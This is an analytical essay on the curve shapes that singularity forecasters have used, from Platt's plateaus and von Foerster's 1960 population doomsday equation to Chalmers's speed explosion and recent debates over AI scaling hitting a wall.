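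In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024) adjusted the model's settings to match the data better. The adjusted model still produced overshoot and collapse within the coming decade, with most of the peaks higher and a few years later than in the 1972 version. Among the settings that changed most were the lifetime of industrial capital and the delay before pollution causes harm. A longer pollution delay lets growth run further past a limit.

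The newsletter article *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* interprets the recalibration as implying a significant slump in the world economy by 2025 at the latest. As an early test, it compares motor vehicle production with the model's curve for industrial output, and the recent production figures don't follow the curve. Since this is only one industry, the mismatch is weak evidence against the model.

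The more basic weakness is that all the data come from the rise. Nebel and colleagues changed the numbers in the equations but not their structure, which already includes the delays and dwindling stocks that make a crash likely. A better fit to the rise doesn't show that the equations describe what comes after the peak. Defenders of the Spike have the same problem with their own curve.

### Taking the word literally

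Lind's essay shows that a writer with no stake in Broderick's term can easily take "spike" literally. He describes three shapes for history. Believers in a Singularity expect a J-curve, which bends up towards the vertical. Gloomy followers of Thomas Malthus, the economist who held that population outgrows its food supply, expect a spike, in which industrial growth overshoots its limits and crashes, perhaps killing much of the human species. An excerpt reached more readers through ArtsJournal, under the title *The Shape Of Things To Come* and with all three shapes in the headline. Readers who met the word "spike" there learned it as the name of a future that Broderick's enthusiasts hoped to avoid.

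Lind thinks the S-curve is most likely. Contraception lets people limit births before hunger limits the population, and birth rates in most developed countries are already below replacement. Many demographers expect the population to peak at around 10 billion. If technology could support 20 or 30 billion people at subsistence level, the population would never reach that limit and so couldn't overshoot it. This is a good answer to Malthus but a weaker one to World3, because Lind sets greenhouse gases aside as a problem of pollution rather than of food or resources, and in World3 pollution alone can cause a collapse.

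Population in ancient Egypt and China seems to have levelled off for centuries after each advance in farming, so the long-term record looks like a set of steps. But he writes that, up close, the flat parts are a series of overshoots and collapses, "Malthusian mini-spikes" caused by wars, revolutions and natural disasters. Broderick had told More that a swell looks like a spike on a long enough graph, but in this case a longer graph makes a series of spikes look like a plateau.

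The word can arguably be read less strictly. Broderick took it from curves that ended in the present, so they couldn't show whether a fall would follow. On that reading, "spike" describes only the record so far. He didn't always use the word this way. In one passage of the book he writes that a Spike "might peak" in much less than a century, and a little later that nobody can even reach the top and slide back down, because the curve climbs faster than anyone can follow.

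In Finney's version of the literal reading, a spike implies an *equally* rapid fall, but nothing in overshoot also makes the fall as fast as the rise. The island's herd took three years to grow from 100 to 800 and lost most of its animals in one year.

Unlike the food that animals eat, knowledge is not used up when engineers apply it. If the standard run came true, factories and harvests would shrink, but most of the knowledge behind them would survive, at least for as long as somebody kept the skills alive. Heinlein's single curve of human achievement counted both the power people use and their advances in mathematics, so it could not have shown the first falling while the second stayed level.

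"Spike" is therefore a poor forecast if people take it literally, and Broderick knew that they did. The word would fit Dwayne's account of the industrial revolution better, if the collapse he expected ever came. Even Clemmensen, who predicted the most sudden rise of anyone on the list, didn't expect a fall afterwards. He wrote that within a short time "everything that can be known, will be known", and anything the laws of physics allow would be achievable. The curve would then run flat.

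## What does a step function say happens after the rise?

A step function jumps once and stays at its new level. As a picture of technology, it implies that people will keep what they gained in the jump but gain little more for a long time afterward. A step function is also flat before the jump. Technology was already advancing before the present century, so the image only works if the coming rise is big enough to make all earlier progress look flat.

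Finney, who proposed the term in 2002, had expected a ceiling for years. Sherwood's *sigmoidia* (1997) quotes a message in which Finney called the growth of computer performance "our old friend, the S curve". He wrote that this growth looked exponential, but so had the growth in sewing machine speed once. Sewing machines hit a limit, and he thought computers probably would too.

### Making an S-curve steeper

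An S-curve has a flat top like a step function's, and it gets closer to a step as its middle gets steeper. In the logistic formula K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))), K is the ceiling, m is the date of the midpoint, and r sets the steepness. The climb from a tenth of the ceiling to nine-tenths takes 4.4/r years, which is a little over four years if r is 1, about five months if r is 10, and about a day and a half if r is 1,000. As r grows without limit, the curve approaches a step function, with a level of zero at every date before m and K at every date after it.

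On the Extropians list, Sandberg suggested the formula 1 + tanh(t), a logistic curve with a ceiling of 2. *Singularity: Generation gap* (Sandberg, 1997) pointed out that such a curve has one special moment, the inflexion point, where it stops bending upwards and starts bending over. The model doesn't fix how steep the curve is there, and Sandberg wrote that it can be "a gentle slope, or a wild near-vertical".

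Someone who predicts a step is claiming that progress will rise fast and then level off, and needs separate evidence for each claim. An S-curve also levels off, but its rise can be slow.

### A step in the level is a spike in the rate

Take a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 and r equal to 1, and count the years from its midpoint.

| Year | Level | Rate (units per year) | Rate as a share of the level |
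|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2 | 1.8 | 98% |
| −2 | 12 | 10.5 | 88% |
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| 2 | 88 | 10.5 | 12% |
| 4 | 98 | 1.8 | 2% |

The level rises from almost nothing to almost 100 and stays there, so its graph is a step. The graph of the rate is a spike, even in Finney's strict sense, because the rate climbs from 1.8 to 25 and drops back to 1.8 exactly as fast as it rose.

So the answer to the question Broderick's audiences kept asking depends on whether it is about the amount of technology, which doesn't come down, or the pace of change, which does. In year 4, new technology arrives as slowly as it did in year −4, but people have about 55 times as much technology as they had then.

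A writer who says, as Publishers Weekly did, that the *rate* of change has spiked can therefore mean the word literally, including the fall, and still expect nobody to lose anything. The same reasoning doesn't justify the word for Broderick's own graph, which showed the level rather than the rate.

However steep the curve gets, its rate of increase still forms a spike. The rate peaks at rK/4, so a larger r makes the spike taller. It also makes the spike narrower, because the area under the spike is the total gain, which is always K, the height of the step.

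Economists usually quote growth as a percentage, shown in the last column of the table. That percentage falls in every row, even in the years when the rate is still rising, so someone who watched only percentage growth would report a slowdown from the start.

Others have predicted a step in percentage growth itself. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, a blog post from an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, expects economic growth to rise from roughly 5 per cent a year to between 70 and 100 per cent over about a decade, some time between the 2020s and the 2040s. The post argues that agriculture sped up growth by a factor of about 250 and the Industrial Revolution by about 60, so the next speed-up might be by a factor of 15, which would cut the doubling time from fifteen years to one. Two earlier cases are weak evidence for a third, and the post calls the estimate a shot in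 the dark. After such a step, percentage growth would level off but the economy would keep growing. An economy that grows at 5 per cent a year is 63 per cent larger after ten years, while one that doubles every year is a thousand times larger.

### Platt's plateaus

John Platt, a biophysicist at the University of Chicago, made the fullest early case for a step. In *The Step to Man*, Platt (1965) argued field by field that many of the changes of the twentieth century were already "past the middle of the S-curve", though most people assumed they would go on indefinitely.

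Platt began with particle accelerators. Their energy had risen from about 500,000 electron volts in the late 1920s to 50 billion in a machine then under construction, a factor of ten every seven years. He doubted that this could continue for another 35 years because of the cost. A machine of 1,000 billion electron volts might need international funding and the work of thousands of physicists and engineers for ten years. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, an international project on this scale, reached 6,800 billion electron volts per beam in 2022, 136 times the energy of the machine being built when Platt wrote 57 years earlier. Growth had slowed, as he expected, to a factor of ten about every 27 years.

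Platt was also right about travel. Stine had looked at much the same rise in speed four years earlier and expected near-infinite speeds by 1982. Platt asked where people would go at such speeds. Above about 100 miles per hour, people travel by air instead of on the ground, and at around 17,000 they are in orbit, which astronauts had already reached. Jets could take civilians almost anywhere on Earth in less than a day, and he didn't think that cutting this to six hours, or to one, could make as great a difference again. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003 and had no successor. The crew of Apollo 10 returned to Earth in 1969 at nearly 25,000 miles per hour, and nobody went faster in the next fifty years.

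Platt's forecast for computers was much less accurate. He estimated that they had improved about 100,000-fold in twenty years, and gave the example of a student who spent two years on a quantum-mechanical calculation. Five years later, an electronic computer did it in 14 minutes. The designers he knew of expected another factor of 10 or 100, but not another 100,000 in the next twenty years. Signals inside a computer can't travel faster than light, and he thought machines would soon reach that limit.

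This was a fairly good forecast for the next twenty years. The fastest computer of 1964 did about 3 million calculations a second, and the fastest of 1985 did nearly 2 billion, about 600 times as many. But Platt was wrong to think that a plateau lay just ahead. By 2022 the fastest machine did about 10¹⁸ calculations a second, more than a hundred billion times the 1964 figure. His worst misjudgement was to doubt that better computers could change people's attitudes and ways of life as much as the computers of 1965 already had.

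Both limits were real physical limits, but they restricted different things. Travellers want to get somewhere, and on a planet of fixed size a fast enough vehicle largely satisfies them. The speed of light restricts only one way of getting more of the calculations that computer users want. Engineers found other ways, making the parts smaller so that signals had less far to go and running many processors at once.

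Platt's other examples have held up unevenly. He thought that once sight and sound could cross the world within two seconds, there was little left to do except extend the networks. The delay has mattered little since, but extending the networks to billions of people was itself a large change. He wrote that medicine had essentially wiped out malaria and tuberculosis, which together still kill more than a million people a year. He projected a population of 6 billion for 2000, which was almost exactly right, and 50 billion for 2120 if growth continued. He hoped that cheap contraception would let the population level off at no more than twice its 1965 size. Growth has slowed a great deal, but the population has passed 8 billion and is still rising.

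We can't quite tell from this record whether Platt was right, because his main claim was about society. He expected it to settle into forms that could absorb "orders of magnitude of further technical development" without much more restructuring. He saw no end to the growth of knowledge, and expected biologists to go on redesigning the human body. He compared the change to adolescence, since a boy stops growing when he reaches manhood but his accomplishments are only beginning. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who finds a plateau dull, as the young listener in Broderick's joke did. But it also makes the claim hard to test, since almost any later invention could count as one of the adult's accomplishments.

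He thought his own time might be the time of fastest change in human history, "either past or to come", and compared it to the shock front of a supersonic aeroplane, a thin region where pressure suddenly rises. He expected people to have greater powers and calmer lives once the front had passed. The comparison is less apt than he supposed, because in a real sonic boom the pressure jumps, falls below where it started and then returns to normal, all within a fraction of a second.

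Platt also described life on the upper level in more detail than most people who have predicted one. If the same number of people were born every decade and nearly all of them lived to 80, half the population would be over 40 and fewer than a fifth would be under 15. Adults with spare time would help raise other people's children, rebuild their own houses and do research in laboratories at home. He suggested that perhaps thousands would climb Everest and millions would ride dolphins, though only the first has happened so far.

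Platt expected the transition to last another 30 or 40 years, which would have put its end between 1995 and 2005. Vinge later chose 2005 as the earliest likely date for superhuman intelligence, so Platt's rise would have ended by the time Vinge's began.

### The Inflexion Point

In a 1998 comment on Vinge's idea, Broderick relayed Sandberg's list of three things people meant by "singularity". The first was the Transcension, in which people turn themselves into something more than human and unknowable, for example by moving their minds into computers. The second was the Inflexion Point, where the great S-curve of progress starts to slow. The third was the Wall, or prediction horizon.

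Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous of the three because it was the most overwhelming. Discussions of it tended to end with someone saying that nobody could predict anything about the world afterwards, much as a believer might appeal to the will of God. The Inflexion Point leaves more to discuss, because an S-curve has a definite second half, in which growth slows and levels off.

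Broderick's paraphrase, that progress at the Inflexion Point "tips over, slowing, and starts to ebb", is true of the rate of progress but not of its level. At year 0 in the table, the rate is about to fall from its peak of 25, while the level is only 50 and will almost double.

The Inflexion Point is a step seen from its middle. Someone who lives at year 0 has seen the level more than quadruple in two years, from 12 to 50. If they expect it to do so again, they will predict 210 for year 2, but the actual level will be 88. The second half of a logistic curve is the first half turned upside down, so the level in year 2 is as far below the ceiling as the level in year −2 was above zero. But they can't use this symmetry unless they know they are in the middle, which requires knowing the ceiling.

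Some people on the Extropians list defined the Singularity as the time when technological development will be at its fastest. Sandberg's web page on the subject reports that the list's own FAQ gave this definition. Platt had said much the same of his own time, without using the word "Singularity". By this definition, progress must slow down after the Singularity, which is the opposite of what most people expect from the term.

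Keith Elis, another list member, argued, like Vinge and Broderick, that new technologies would keep replacing those that had levelled off. Sandberg answered that the laws of physics limit what any technology can do, so technology as a whole probably follows an S-curve too, although its ceiling is very high. The following month, he ruled out a vertical asymptote using the Bekenstein bound, a result in physics that limits how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold.

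The ceiling on storage is very high. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) puts the bound for one kilogram of matter about a metre across at around 10⁴³ bits. A kilogram of present-day hard disks holds roughly 10¹⁴ bits, about 96 doublings below the bound. At one doubling every two years, reaching it would take about 190 years. Sandberg admits that such limits are very wide and at most rule out infinite storage.

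His argument gives a reason to expect the flat top of the step, but not the sudden rise before it. A level that never falls and can't pass a ceiling has to settle somewhere, but it could settle after one jump, after a dozen or after a slow creep that lasts ten thousand years.

Sandberg's 2009 paper offers a mechanism that could produce both the rapid rise and the levelling off. The model assumes a finite number of useful facts about nature. The rate of discovery is proportional to what people already know, which helps them find more, multiplied by what is left to find. Progress is therefore slow at first, when people know little, and slows again when few facts remain undiscovered. Sandberg calls the transition from a pre-technological state to "a maximally advanced state" historically very brief. The model is simple and produces the right shape, but nobody knows how many useful facts there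 are, or whether the number is finite.

He thought some things could keep growing. A civilisation that spreads through space at nearly the speed of light reaches a volume that grows as the cube of time, so the information it stores could grow without end. But growth as the cube of time slows in percentage terms, from 3 per cent a year after a century to 0.3 per cent after a thousand years.

### How high is the step for AI?

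AI forecasters have recently begun to set an upper limit on progress in their fastest scenarios. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a 2025 paper by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill from the research organisation Forethought, considers several versions of Good's intelligence explosion. In the classic version, AI improves its own software. They add two feedback loops, through the design of computer chips and through their manufacture. They ask whether progress would accelerate and how far it could go before reaching "effective physical limits".

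A loop that accelerates and then meets a limit produces a lopsided step, which rises slowly for a long time, climbs very steeply and then levels off fairly abruptly. On a hyperbolic curve held back by Benford's resistive term, growth is fastest two-thirds of the way up, compared with halfway on a logistic curve.

The height of the ceiling has little effect on how long such a rise takes. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes four-fifths as long as the one before. Ten doublings take 54 months and multiply the level by about a thousand. Twenty take 59 months and multiply it by about a million. Someone who puts the ceiling a thousand times too low would get the date of the plateau wrong by less than half a year, but would expect a very different world from the one that follows.

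The height is also what researchers know least about. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models the software loop by running it many times with different assumptions, including different distances to the limit. In a comment on the online version, an author explained that those distances came from interviewees' guesses about how far AI could improve on the efficiency of the human brain, and that reviewers had then checked the results. The author called these estimates "especially speculative" and accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than the model allowed. They also accepted that a wider range would make really dramatic explosions more likely.

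Software progress alone would therefore follow a step, if the loop ever starts and runs until it reaches the limit. The flat part may not last, because software that makes the best possible use of today's chips can improve again when better chips arrive. If chip design and manufacture also speed up, progress looks more like a staircase, and its final level depends on limits to energy and materials that are even harder to estimate.

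### "Step change"

Most people who talk about steps in AI today don't mean that progress will level off afterwards. "Step change" has become an ordinary phrase for any large improvement, and even the mathematical term "step function" is now used that way. In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, and 87.5 per cent when it used far more computing power. The company's earlier model GPT-4o had scored about 5 per cent. François Chollet, who created the test, called the result a "step-function increase in AI capabilities".

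He was describing the jump and didn't suggest that AI would stay at the new level. The test scores were bound to flatten soon anyway, because they can't exceed 100 per cent.

Scores can also jump when the underlying ability has improved steadily. Sandberg gives a simple model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence improves at a constant rate from a very low start. People hardly notice differences between machines far below human level, so for a long time nothing seems to happen. The machines then pass through the fairly narrow human range, and observers report a sudden leap. A test set at human difficulty can have the same effect, because a system that steadily gets better at puzzles will fail nearly all of them until it is good enough to solve many at once.

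## What does "the wall" mean?

Finney proposed a vertical wall as a better picture than the Spike, meaning a line on a graph. Broderick, in his joke about the doorstep salesman, turned it into a blank wall that nobody can see past. The householder who slams the door probably understands "wall" in a third, more ordinary sense, as something that stops you.

These meanings lead to very different forecasts:

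- A barrier to sight is a date beyond which people can foresee nothing useful. Progress may continue behind it at any speed.
- A vertical line is a date at which the amount of technology grows without limit.
- An obstacle is a point at which progress stops, or nearly stops.

Someone who says that technology is heading for a wall could therefore be predicting incomprehensible progress, infinite progress or none at all.

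### A barrier to sight

Vinge's "opaque wall across the future" described a problem for science fiction writers, whose job was to describe particular technologies. They could once set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead. By 1993, Vinge wrote, their careful extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future, and even interplanetary empires seemed to belong to a time after humans. He expected other people to have the same difficulty. He had already heard comic book writers worry about how to draw a spectacular effect once everyday technology could produce anything visible.

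In 1998, responding to Sandberg's list of meanings, Vinge confirmed that a "wall" or "prediction horizon" was part of what he had wanted "singularity" to convey. He treated the two terms as equivalent, but a horizon, unlike a wall, recedes as you approach it. Suppose people can foresee the effects of only three more doublings of technology. If the doubling time is always 25 years, they can always see 75 years ahead, so the limit of their vision moves forward by a year every year and they never reach it.

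On a hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes half the time left before the asymptote. Suppose people can see three doublings ahead. Forty years before the asymptote, three doublings take 35 years, so people can see to within five years of it. Eight years before, three doublings take seven years, so they can see to within one year of it. The limit of their vision has moved only four years in 32, so it now behaves much more like a wall.

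Broderick's claim that exponential change creates a horizon is true but unremarkable, because on an exponential curve the horizon has always been there, at the same distance. Vinge doesn't need a particular curve, since he places his wall at an event, the creation of the first mind greater than human. He did offer one sign that the horizon was getting closer. When he began writing in the mid-1960s, it seemed easy to find ideas that would take decades to enter the general culture, but by 1993 he put the delay at about eighteen months. He admitted that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older.

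Failing to predict something is also different from being unable to understand it. Templeton (2008), in *Better word than "singularity"*, proposed a replacement for Vinge's term, and a reader answered that the singularity must already exist, because there are already things people can't understand and a point they can't see beyond. Templeton replied that a real singularity would be a point you could not see past even if someone fully explained what was there, so an uncertain future isn't enough. He wrote that you could educate a hunter-gatherer from Java to live in modern society, but not *Homo erectus*.

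Templeton's version is a much stronger claim. Few people in 1980 predicted the web, but almost anyone from 1980 could learn to use it in an afternoon. Progress could be fast enough to make forecasts useless and still produce only things that people could understand later. Evidence about the speed of progress therefore doesn't support his version, which depends on what greater minds would be like.

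### Bostrom's three claims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who took part in Hanson's 1998 discussion, complained that writers used "the singularity" for at least three separate things:

- *Verticality*: technology develops extremely fast.
- *Superintelligence*: someone creates a mind greater than human.
- *Unpredictability*: beyond a certain date people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

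Bostrom thought Vinge believed all three but couldn't tell whether Vinge's definition of a singularity included all three. If the first two came true and people could still foresee a good deal, one could say either that no singularity had happened or that one had happened and Vinge was wrong about what it would be like. Bostrom called the question purely verbal but worth settling so that people didn't talk past each other.

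He was not at all sure that unpredictability would follow from the other two. Unpredictability implies that people can't find out what lies ahead, which is a much stronger claim than that they don't know. Anyone convinced of it would also have no reason to try to make the event go well, since they couldn't know where any action would lead. He thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition, because it tended to create "a mental block".

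Bostrom himself predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were many competing superintelligences, economics would help predict their behavior. His most ambitious argument, which he called the track hypothesis, was that a forecaster who can list the likely makers of a superintelligence and their values can also list the states in which the world might end up. He reasoned that the makers choose the superintelligence's aims, that it has no reason to change the most basic ones, and that it has enormous power to rearrange the world to suit them.

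The argument about values is the weakest of these because, as Bostrom himself said, it works only if the makers succeed in giving the machine the values they intended. Much of the later research on AI safety starts from the fear that they will fail. But Bostrom's examples don't all have to be right, because one reliable prediction would refute the claim that nobody can predict anything beyond the wall.

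Finney made a different argument against the wall in a post included in a selection from the list's debate, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He was responding to the common claim that humans would understand posthumans no better than insects understand humans. Finney answered that insects manage rather well. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is a crude but successful model, and lice and cockroaches thrive around humans. By the same analogy, humans might correctly predict the few things about posthumans that matter most to human survival.

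Vinge kept his intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but said he had no decisive argument for it and had found Hanson's more level-headed view increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years. A superhuman mind might have a conscious part not much deeper than a person's, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath. He defended only the milder claim that progress would be harder to understand than in the past, and thought that in a slow transition speculating about such minds would be "a matter of life and death". Fog is a better image for this position than a wall, because fog hides details before it hides large shapes.

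### A vertical line

Vinge was just as cautious about verticality, which he called only "a plausible side effect" of superintelligence. Computers can run simulations faster than brains can, and he thought the resulting speed-up would *look* vertical to people used to the human pace.

Hanson thought Vinge's timescale was the part that most needed an argument. Most people would accept that such changes were possible over a billion years, he wrote, but Vinge expected them within a few years. In the posts collected by Finney and colleagues, Hanson raised two problems with tying progress to processor speed. Economic growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on growth. Finney replied that computers might still be too small a share of the world's total thinking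 to matter. Hanson answered that if computers came to dominate the economy and kept growing at their present pace, the economy might double every two years, which would be astonishing by any historical standard but still exponential growth.

The line becomes vertical only if computers speed up their own improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this a "speed explosion" and credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985, with a shorter version by Yudkowsky in 1996. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and then machines as good as the engineers take over the design work. Their first doubling also takes two years, but the resulting machines work twice as fast, so the second takes one year. The third takes six months, and the fourth takes three.

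The time taken by n doublings is 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years.

| Doublings | Speed | Time if the intervals keep halving | Time at a constant two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 years | 2 years |
| 3 | 8 times | 3½ years | 6 years |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 34 hours short of 4 years | 20 years |
| 20 | about a million times | 2 minutes short of 4 years | 40 years |

Any number of doublings fits into four years, but the calculation doesn't give a date for the start of those years. An online copy of Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, summarises his forecast for human-level AI as between 2022 and 2076, a range more than thirteen times as long as the four-year explosion.

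### The assumption that fails first

A reader of Templeton's post worked out the same series and pointed to "a big assumption", that engineers can get around any physical limits to computation. Chalmers also names the laws of physics as the obstacle to infinity. But those limits may be very far off. Sandberg estimated that information storage could double about 96 more times before reaching its limit.

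The series would break much sooner, because it requires every part of the work to speed up along with the designers. An advanced chip takes roughly three months to manufacture, however quickly it was designed. The fourth doubling is due three months after the third, which leaves no time for design. So the schedule fails after three and a half years, when computers are only eight times as fast as at the start.

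Suppose manufacturing takes three months of the initial two-year cycle and never gets faster, while the rest is design work that speeds up as before. Ten doublings then take about six years, and twenty take about eight and a half. The pace approaches one doubling every three months, so growth is extremely fast but has no vertical asymptote. Even a fixed delay of one day per doubling would remove the asymptote.

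Chip design has also become harder. Bostrom later argued that roughly constant effort had kept doubling the capacity of computer systems, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad describes Thorstad's objection to this argument. Economists have estimated that keeping chips improving at the usual pace took about 18 times as much research by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Over the 21 or so doublings in between, that works out to about 14 per cent more work for each doubling than for the one before.

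This would slow the speed explosion without removing its asymptote. If each doubling takes 14 per cent more work than the one before and the machines work twice as fast, each interval is 0.57 times as long as the last, instead of 0.5, and the infinite series of intervals adds up to about 4.7 years. The asymptote disappears only if each doubling needs at least twice as much work as the one before. Thorstad's objection is a good reason to distrust Bostrom's reading of the past, but the factory is a bigger problem for the vertical line.

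Yudkowsky moved away from the argument. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later marked his 1996 article "obsolete". In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined giving Intel's engineers sealed computers from ten years in the future, and doubted that chips would then improve in proportion to the computers' extra speed. This case differs slightly, because human engineers with better tools still think at human speed, but it suggests that much of their work isn't limited by the speed of their computers.

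Speed is also different from intelligence. In Chalmers's fullest version, each generation is twice as fast as the last and 10 per cent more intelligent, so both quantities pass every finite level within the four years. He thinks the most promising objection is that returns might diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a gain of 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The combined gain would never exceed about 21 per cent, however many generations there were. The graph of speed would still become a vertical line, but intelligence would rise slightly and then level off.

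Vinge had disowned the infinity, but Broderick, who described a trajectory going "straight up", came much closer to expecting a real vertical asymptote. His larger curve also ran off the top of the graph, but any rising line can do that if the graph isn't tall enough. Another of Templeton's readers insisted that "an asymptote going to infinity" was one of the best descriptions of the singularity, and explained it as technology growing an extreme amount in a short time. Templeton replied that this wasn't infinity, however far it might seem.

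### Infinite people by Friday the thirteenth

The best-known forecast with a real asymptote concerned population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated in *Doomsday*, an article in *Science*, that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

Von Foerster and colleagues, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, justified their curve by arguing that humans can communicate and form coalitions against nature. Each extra person might then make survival easier for everyone else, and growth per head would rise with the population. Biologists usually assume that animals get in each other's way, so a population grows more slowly as it gets crowded and follows an S-curve.

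If growth per head is roughly proportional to the population, the result is a hyperbola. They collected 24 independent estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the best fit:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

Here N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until 2026.87, or mid-November 2026. The curve missed the historical estimates by about 7 per cent on average, and the paper gave the uncertainty in the date as five and a half years either way. By the paper's calculation, the evidence available in their own times would have let Charlemagne predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

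The table compares their formula with United Nations estimates for the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For early October 2026, with about five weeks to go, the formula gives 1.7 trillion people, while the real figure is about 8.3 billion. For 12 November it gives about 62 trillion, which would leave each person roughly two square metres of land. Von Foerster and colleagues had foreseen this crowding. They thought technology would keep up with the demand for food, so people's great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

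The growth rate fell below the doomsday forecast well before the population did. The forecast required growth of 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 1.9 per cent in the mid-1970s and nearly 4 per cent in 2000. Actual growth was about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s, above the required rate, but then declined and fell below it in the mid-1970s. Because growth had earlier been faster than required, the population stayed above the curve until the early 1990s. Anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the forecast was accurate, or even slightly too low, for more than fifteen years after growth fell below the required rate.

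Growth slowed because people had fewer children. Women had about five each on average in the early 1960s and have a little over two today. Parents chose smaller families as child deaths fell, girls stayed longer at school, people moved to cities and contraception spread. Von Foerster and colleagues had recommended a cut to "just a little above two children" per family. They thought this would require a control mechanism, perhaps laws or heavy taxes on larger families, and that it would be extraordinarily difficult to set up. China used coercion, but in most countries the change came without any such mechanism.

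They were right that people cooperate and invent, but their theory left out that people could also want fewer children. The stated uncertainty of five and a half years didn't account for this, because it measured only how precisely the data fixed the date if the curve was correct. The curve also fails when extended backwards. It puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before any estimate of when the universe began, as they pointed out.

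Like Stine's infinite speeds, the infinite population was a sign that the formula would break down before its final date. Von Foerster and colleagues didn't expect the population to become infinite, and they wanted people to act before that date. Vinge later used "singularity" similarly, for the breakdown of a model.

### An obstacle

Vinge also described a future in which progress runs into an obstacle. Some researchers at a 1992 workshop had suggested that a single neuron might do far more computing than people generally believed. If so, Vinge wrote, computers might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and nobody would manage to automate the design of better hardware. Hardware improvement would begin to stall in the early 2000s. He thought people would probably remember this period as a golden age, and it would also be "an end of progress".

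By 1998 Vinge considered software the most likely cause of such a failure. He gave the obstacle a mock-scientific name, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Under the Counterpoint, the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Hardware a thousand times better than some starting point might support software of quality 3, and hardware a million times better might support only quality 6. Vinge said he wasn't claiming this was true and hadn't defined the "effectiveness" of software. He imagined analysts in 2050 using a law like this to explain why every attempt at a really complex system had collapsed.

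He suggested a way to tell which future was coming. If programmers kept building powerful systems by deterministic engineering, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable methods more like biology, and people began to describe the most powerful systems the way they describe animals, he thought the Singularity was more likely. Today's leading AI systems fit the second description fairly well, since developers train them on data and can't fully predict what they will do.

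The Counterpoint wouldn't stop progress by itself. Under this law, software keeps improving by equal steps as long as hardware keeps doubling at a constant pace. Chess programs have improved in a similar way. A blog post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) shows that their playing strength rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and algorithmic efficiency grew exponentially. The post uses this as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

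The evidence is weaker than it looks because of the scale used. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player with a 100-point lead can expect to score 64 per cent. Every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a straight line in Elo is an exponential in those odds. Chalmers points out that almost any measure of intelligence that explodes can be rescaled, perhaps logarithmically, so that it doesn't. Rescaling can make apparently runaway growth look steady, but it can't make a program stop improving, so an obstacle in the strict sense would show up on either scale.

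### "Hitting a wall" in AI

In AI, "wall" now nearly always means an obstacle. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022. Deep learning trains large networks of simple units on data, and many researchers expected the networks to keep improving as they got bigger. Marcus argued that this expectation rested on observed patterns that, unlike laws of physics, might not last. Larger models predicted text better, but he saw signs that scaling was already faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He wanted researchers to combine networks with an older method, manipulating symbols by explicit rules.

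OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, and it was much better than its predecessors at reasoning and exams. It still made up facts, so Marcus's complaint about reliability held up better than his claim that deep learning was hitting a wall.

The dispute revived in November 2024. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Within days, Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the gains from pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the stage at which a model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. In December, Sutskever said this was because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to learn from.

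Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered the reports by posting "there is no wall". That December, Sundar Pichai of Google said that the easy gains were gone and the hill was getting steeper. A steeper hill slows a climber, but a steeper slope on the graphs that Broderick and Finney argued about would mean faster progress.

Diminishing returns were already known. OpenAI researchers had found in 2020 that ten times as much computing power cut a language model's prediction error by only about a tenth. In 2024 it was unclear whether even that rate could continue. The reports seem to have been broadly right about Orion, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, a costly model with modest gains. By then, however, the company was also improving its systems by training them to reason at length before answering. This work produced o3, the model that made what Chollet called a "step-function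 increase" in December 2024. Much as Broderick would have hoped, a new S-curve had started while the earlier one was flattening.

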